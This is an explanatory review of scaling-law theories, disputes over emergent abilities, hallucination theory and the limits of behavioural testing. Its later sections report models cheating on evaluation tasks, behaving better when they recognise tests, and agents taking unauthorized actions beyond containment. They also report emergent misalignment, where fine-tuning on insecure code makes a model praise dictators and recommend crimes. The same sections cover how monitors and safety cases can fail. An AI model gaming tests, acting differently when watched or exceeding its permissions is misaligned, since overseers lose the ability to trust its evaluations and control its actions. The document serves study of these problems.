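Researchers have proposed several explanations of why the loss falls as a power of model size or data. Some predict the exponent, while others can only be fitted to one already measured.

**The geometry of the data.** In 2020 Sharma and Kaplan related the exponent to the number of dimensions in which the data vary. Suppose a network with N parameters can divide a *d*-dimensional space into about N cells. The width of each cell then shrinks as N^(−1/*d*). If the network approximates a smooth function by a linear piece in each cell, its error grows as the square of the width and its squared error as the fourth power, which gives a loss proportional to N^(−4/*d*). To get Chinchilla's α, text would need between 11 and 12 dimensions. But this calculation infers *d* from the exponent. Predicting the exponent would require measuring *d* independently and fairly precisely, because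 15 dimensions would lower the exponent from 0.35 to 0.27.

In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns separate skills, starting with those needed most often to predict its training text. If the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*), a model that has learned the first *n* skills still lacks skills with a total frequency proportional to about 1/*n*^*a*. With *a* = 0.5, learning four times as many skills halves the remaining loss. This would reconcile smooth loss with sudden abilities, since the model could learn each skill abruptly while its total loss, summed over thousands of skills, fell smoothly. But there is no agreed list of the skills in ordinary text, so researchers choose *a* to match the measured loss.

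**Superposition.** *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the interference that superposition causes between features. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*. If the loss comes from this interference, doubling the width *m* should halve the loss.

They tested this on small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. When the networks represented only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the explanation based on skills. When the networks squeezed in all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for many frequency distributions, though not when the frequencies dropped very steeply.

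For four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width, which is close to 1 but differs from it by about twice the stated error. They did not adjust the theory to get this value, though researchers already knew that the loss of these models followed a power law. Other theories also give 1/*m*, including one in which many parameters do the same task with independent errors, so the match doesn't show that superposition is the cause. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict α, the exponent for the number of parameters, because it also depends on how much the model gains from extra layers.

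**The statistics of language.** Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, say that no earlier theory had quantitatively predicted an exponent for a modern language model trained on natural text. Theirs concerns the amount of data and has three steps:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, in proportion to *n*^(−κ).
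2. In a text of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A model can therefore detect real ones only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2κ)).
3. The more context a perfect predictor has, the less uncertain it is about the next token. This uncertainty approaches its limit in proportion to *n*^(−γ). Inserting the distance from step 2 gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2κ)).

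They measured both decay rates on two collections of text. For TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and κ was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times more text should extend the usable context 3.7-fold and reduce the excess loss by 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The losses of transformers trained on increasing amounts of text from each collection closely followed the predicted slopes.

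This is the best example so far of an exponent calculated from something other than the curve it describes, but the calculation still depends partly on training. Nobody can count every possible 20-token context, so Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models to estimate γ. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect, which the researchers expect to be false for shallow networks. It has been tested only on contexts of a few tens of tokens, while current models process more than 100,000.

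The predicted exponents are also much smaller than the 0.366 in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The texts differ, but the fitting method may also contribute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the irreducible loss, E, can make an exponent appear less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues omit this term when they rescale their curves, as if the loss could fall to zero.

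*On the origin of neural scaling laws* also reports experiments that trained models to predict random walks on graphs, in which each token is a neighbour of the previous one. Power laws fitted the losses about as well as they fit those for natural language, and sometimes better. Cagnetta and colleagues note that these data need not contain any explicit power law. Power-law frequencies of words or skills are therefore not necessary for a power law in the loss. They may still be the right explanation for language, but the existence of a power law in the loss is not enough to show this.

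### Equal loss, different abilities

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict a model's abilities. The drop of 0.0175 from doubling Chinchilla's size could come from about 75 new abilities, each lowering the loss as little as getting the last digit of sums right. It could also come entirely from slightly better guesses at names and common phrases, with no new abilities.

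Whether loss predicts ability depends partly on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to ability across different model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), as long as the pretraining data stay the same. If two models predicted web text equally well but one was trained on far more mathematics, we would expect that one to solve more equations. Developers change their data from one model to the next, so they can't assume that a relationship measured on old models still holds.

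### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones scored far above it. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring method often creates the jump. Many tests count an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

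| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers completely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model could improve steadily from 50% to 80% accuracy per token and still seem unable to do the task. Further improvement to 99% would then look like a sudden new ability. Small tests can make the change look even more sudden. At 50% accuracy per token, about one answer in 1,000 is completely right, so a 200-question test would give a score of zero 82% of the time.

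Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored the answers of GPT-3 models with measures that give partial credit, and most of the jumps in performance became smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some discontinuities could be real.

Their argument is mathematically correct and useful to forecasters, who can measure accuracy per token in small models and calculate when fully correct answers will become common. The all-or-nothing score is still valid, though, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that doesn't run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of measure depends on what counts as mastering the task, as well as on the mathematics.

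### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Partial credit did not remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points to modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks, where the improvement still looks discontinuous. It also questions how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo counted emergent abilities across a large collection of tests. Their emergence score divides the range of results by the median step between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a median step of 10, so the score is 8.5. That was too low for the ability to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump.

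*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a more direct test on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. The study replaced accuracy with two continuous measures: the probability a model gives to the correct option, and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Performance still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. The study therefore proposes defining emergence by loss instead of size, calling an ability emergent if models above some loss lack it and models below that loss have it. This makes models of different sizes easier to compare, but a forecaster who has seen only the flat part of the curve still doesn't know where the threshold is.

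*Evidence of Phase Transitions* found that several continuous measures of small transformers, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly and together. A single badly chosen score can't explain this. But measures such as word length and vocabulary are related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

### The same model, trained 200 times

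A scaling curve usually has one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. For one task, addition, they used 200 seeds at each model size, trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on adding 40-digit numbers.

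At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher with one run per size could see either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the random seeds.

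Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. If we train one model at each size, the first three might fail and the last two succeed, which would look like a threshold between the third and fourth sizes. With other random seeds, the second might succeed and the third fail. Neither pattern would reflect anything special about a particular size.

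These experiments do show real thresholds, but at smaller sizes. No one-layer model learned to add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Some runs first succeeded at three layers, well below the size at which most runs did. Zhao and colleagues take this smallest successful size as the minimum capacity for the task. A single run at each size would probably have overestimated that minimum.

The results still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. All-or-nothing scoring therefore did not create the groups. This is a problem both for the claim that continuous measures make sudden abilities smooth and predictable and for the original claim that an ability appears at a particular scale.

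Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with 0.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output matrix with random values, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When the share was above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. With a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs scored around 25% or higher even when the share was 10%.

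The 80 models' losses on MMLU questions also fell into two groups, while the distribution of their ordinary training losses had a single smooth peak. Developers who looked only at the training loss would not have known which models had failed.

This experiment is weaker evidence about abilities than the one on addition. The runs shared nearly all their pretrained parameters, so they were not independent, and the models that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a model learned the format rather than what it knew about the subjects. A jump in an ordinary benchmark score may also reflect a new ability to follow the format.

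A third experiment trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on the grammatical structure of the sentence and one on the order of its words. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most of the six-layer models followed the grammatical rule, but some always followed the word-order rule. More capacity made the models more consistent but did not ensure that they all learned the same rule.

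### How well forecasts of abilities work

To forecast a benchmark score, researchers often predict the loss of a larger model and then use smaller models to estimate what score goes with that loss. An error in the first step carries over into the second, which can add errors of its own. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on the relationship between loss and task scores. Only 39% of cases closely followed a linear trend, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely.

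Some of the other 61% can still be predicted, because a curve can be smooth without being straight, but forecasters would need to know its shape in advance. *Small-Scale Experiments* lists tasks where scores jump, tasks where larger models do worse, and tasks where scores fall and then recover. It concludes that carefully chosen measures reduce these irregularities but do not eliminate them.

Variation between random seeds can produce some of the falls in performance. Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes in which average accuracy on a counting task fell as models grew, because fewer runs succeeded. Average accuracy among the successful runs did not fall. They suggest forecasting a run's chance of success separately from the score of a successful run, which would require more than one run at each size.

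Pooling many models and benchmarks gives a much steadier trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Averaging accounts for some of this steadiness. If 50 benchmarks each jump from 20% to 80% at a different time, their average rises by 1.2 points at each jump and looks almost smooth. The index also tracks the best model at each date, and developers changed their data, training methods and budgets over that period, so its rise doesn't show how capability depends on model size. Even a correct forecast of the index wouldn't identify which abilities the next model will gain.

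Forecasts of scores on single benchmarks can be far off. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a median forecast of 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but models reached 33%. A small error in timing can cause a miss this large. If a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve and takes a year to rise from 10% to 90%, it goes from 14% to 33% in about three months.

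## Tests of behaviour: what the gaps mean for predicting and trusting a model

Theory and scaling curves don't reliably predict what a new model can do, so developers and users find out mostly by testing it. But a test covers a limited number of cases, and people can give a model any text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ask how we can understand such a system from a finite number of tests. The answer depends on which untested cases we can assume are like the tested ones.

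### From a test to use in the world

Suppose a law firm wants a model to find the notice period in contracts. It tests the model on 500 contracts drawn at random from its files, and the model gets 475 right. The firm can conclude that the model is about 95% accurate on the whole collection, give or take 2 points. It needs no theory of language models to do so, because random sampling makes the tested contracts representative of the rest.

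A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that someone else chose, and a good score is evidence of how a model will do in other uses only if the new cases are similar in the respects that matter. An engineer who has tested one steel beam can judge whether another is similar enough, because engineers know from mechanics what a beam's strength depends on. We have no such theory for language models, so people tend to assume that two tasks are alike for a model if they are alike for a person.

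This assumption can be badly wrong. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, and it gave the right answer, 622.4. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. A person would find the two calculations equally hard, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet.

Distribution shift can therefore make a test score misleading even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model correctly answers 99% of routine questions and 50% of unusual ones. If 2% of the test questions are unusual, it scores 98%, but its accuracy for users falls to 79% if 40% of their questions are unusual. We could correct for the difference if we knew which questions were unusual for the model, but judging by the temperature example, we often don't.

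Leaked test questions cause a similar problem. Gan and colleagues point out that when benchmark questions are in the training data, evaluators have to distinguish reasoning from recall. Users' own questions are less likely to be in the training data, so the model may do worse on them even if they look like the benchmark's.

### Facts that appear only once

In a few cases, theory predicts where a model will fail. One is hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

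The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing invented. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday the training text never gave. A model that imitates its source well will give birthdays for such people about as often as the source does, but it has to guess the dates, so each has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

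The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration, explained below. For birthdays, *E* is 364. With *s* = 20% and δ = 0, the error rate is guaranteed to be at least 7.7% for a million examples, 18.0% for 100 million and 19.3% for 10 billion. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get close to this limit under the theorem's assumptions.

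This result follows from a more general theorem about recognizing true statements. We can turn any language model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the classifier can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, the model will also produce false ones. The theorem also covers errors with other causes. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The word's spelling determines the right answer, so this is not an arbitrary fact like a birthday. A related model, R1, spelled out the word in its chain of thought and correctly counted one D.

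The theorem about single facts makes three main assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so no pattern in the data helps to predict them.
- The training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real data, which do contain errors, to make hallucination more frequent.
- The model is calibrated, which in its usual sense means that statements it gives a 30% probability turn out to be true about 30% of the time. The theorem needs only a weaker version of this.

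Pretraining tends to produce calibration, because a model that is systematically too confident could lower its loss by becoming less confident, but post-training can undo this. The theorem therefore does not show that chatbots must hallucinate. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

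Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that chatbots still hallucinate because of the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

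### How well the theory of hallucination holds up

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. They fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and varied how many of them appeared only once. The models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. In much simpler models that predict each word from the one before, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50% as the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%.

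Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated one of the fine-tuned models by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training, which cut its hallucination rate by about 40%. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and only early repetition helped them. The strength of the relationship varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns did not try to predict exact rates.

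Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They used Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, in which a statement counts as true if it can occur in the source of the training text. In this setting, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone does not prevent this.

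Both this result and Kalai and Vempala's assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this is reasonable for birthdays but not for science, because it would mean a model could hardly ever make a discovery. They assume instead that the data make some unseen statements plausible. If a fraction γ of a model's plausible new statements are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false statement. At γ = 50%, that is one discovery for every false statement, and at 20% it is one for every four. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models correctly predicted more results from after their knowledge cutoffs when their training data contained more single facts. The rare facts that the theory links to hallucination may also help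 models make discoveries.

Researchers also dispute the account of incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that transformers can't know anything, so better incentives can't correct their beliefs. This objection matters little for the theorem, which concerns only the probabilities that a model gives to texts. The rate of false answers can also differ a lot between models, as it does between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, whether or not either of them knows anything.

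Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers don't agree on what to count. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as a confident error. Many of the others also count answers in which the model expresses uncertainty.

### Answers that are improbable as text

Because pretraining teaches a model to predict text, McCoy and colleagues expected models to be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. They also expected models to do better on common tasks and, to a lesser extent, on probable inputs. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

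| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

Bayes' rule explains the effect of the answer's probability. Suppose a model decodes a word letter by letter and its working favours STAZ over STAY by 20 to 1. If STAY is 1,000 times more common in text, the combined odds favour STAY by 50 to 1. Choosing STAY sensibly corrects a slip in the working when the message is ordinary English, but it produces an error when the answer really is STAZ. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4 sometimes produced the right letters in its written steps, then replaced them with a more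 common word in its final answer.

Both models are from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are out of date. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the effect appears in a range of models. In 2024 the same group tested o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It was much more accurate overall but still did better when the answer was probable. Current models can write out long calculations or run a program, so they may well decode a short cipher whatever it contains. The effect can appear only on tasks where a model still makes mistakes.

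The prediction covered only the direction of the effect, and nobody could have calculated 51% and 13% in advance. It still helps testers by identifying one way that cases which look alike to people can differ for a model. A test of only ordinary sentences would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-4 could decode serial numbers or passwords.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Other failures came as a surprise. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Betley and colleagues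 called this emergent misalignment.

The insecure code alone can't explain the change. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code didn't show it either. None of the theories in the earlier sections gave a reason to expect this behaviour. A generalization bound for the fine-tuned model, for example, could have limited its errors on similar programming requests, but not on questions about dictators.

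*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the effect in other models and with other data, including bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

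These rates depend on the questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The kind of misconduct depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to make harmful recommendations.

The leading explanation is that the pretrained model can already imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one. This would account for the security-course result, because a helpful teacher might write the same insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides causal evidence. It identifies a small set of internal directions that exist before fine-tuning and are common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Blocking these directions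 during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to the original model produced it.

This doesn't explain why training changes the character instead of just teaching the model to write insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* describes Soligo and colleagues' proposal that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and reaches a lower loss. If so, emergent misalignment is a case of inductive bias, since both solutions fit the training examples but training tends to produce the broad one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cautions that researchers have supported the rival explanations with different data, models and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against each other. All the explanations also came after the effect was discovered. A stronger test would be to predict which new datasets will cause it, and how strongly.

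Further training may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. After the second round, the models did much better on the standard tests for emergent misalignment. But even those that passed sometimes gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training data. A developer who used only the standard tests would have concluded that the second round had solved the problem.

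### When a model responds to the test

A model can also distort a measurement by cheating, which means getting credit in a way the test's designers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR does not consider these figures robust.

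Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the tasks it cheated on are left out. None of these figures is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving those tasks out assumes they were no harder than the rest, but a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly.

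Models can also often recognize a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Recognizing a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. Later that year, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations related to being tested, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognizing them, although the suppression may also have disrupted other parts of its computation.

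If its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may have learned to behave well in those situations without intending to deceive anyone. The behaviour of the models in *Conditional misalignment* similarly depends on what the prompt looks like. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

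### Grounds for trust without a full theory

The best evidence that a model will do a particular job is usually a test on a random sample of cases from that job, like the law firm's. Such a test detects common mistakes well but rare ones poorly. If a model makes no mistakes in 1,000 random cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could still make up to 30,000 errors a day. To rule out an error rate above one in a million with the same confidence, we would need about three million cases without an error. The firm would also have to repeat its test whenever it changed the model or started receiving a different kind of contract.

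Generalization bounds also apply only to cases from the same source as the training data. They are most useful when there are too few labelled examples to set some aside for a separate test.

Inspecting a model's internal computation could in principle reveal problems that tests miss, such as behaviour that changes when the model is being tested. At present, inspection is better at finding problems than at ruling them out, because researchers can explain only part of what a large model does.

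Monitoring means checking a model's actions during real use, so there is no gap between test and use. But serious misconduct is rare, so most alarms can be false. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so someone has to check about 100 alarms for each real problem. Monitoring works better for actions that people can stop or reverse, such as a payment that waits for approval.

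A safety case combines several kinds of evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them, and OpenAI called for safety cases for AI in September 2026. For example, a safety case might argue that an agent can't leak customer data because it has no network access, and that a monitor would detect any attempt to gain that access. Reviewers can examine each claim, and some don't depend on how the model behaves.

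But the argument fails if any of the claims it needs is false. With three independent claims, each 95% certain, the conclusion is only 86% certain. Claims about containment can be wrong. In 2026, several laboratories reported that their agents had taken unauthorized actions, in some cases outside the environments meant to contain them.

Some people think reliable use has never required a full theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years, relying on experience and trials, before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Regulators still approve drugs mainly because trials show they are safe and effective, even when nobody fully understands how they work.

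The usual reply is that a pill has the same effect on a patient's blood whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a model can behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, while people use the same chatbot for almost anything. And a drug's composition stays the same after approval, but developers update their models often.

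How much these differences matter depends on how the model is used. If it has a narrow job, such as reading contracts, the firm can mix test contracts with real ones so that nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. The firm can then rely on the results much as a doctor relies on a clinical trial. A test is much harder to disguise when the model is an agent that works for days with access to real systems, because the test environment has to imitate everything the agent might check. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence, so the agent's operators have more reason to limit its access and check what it does.
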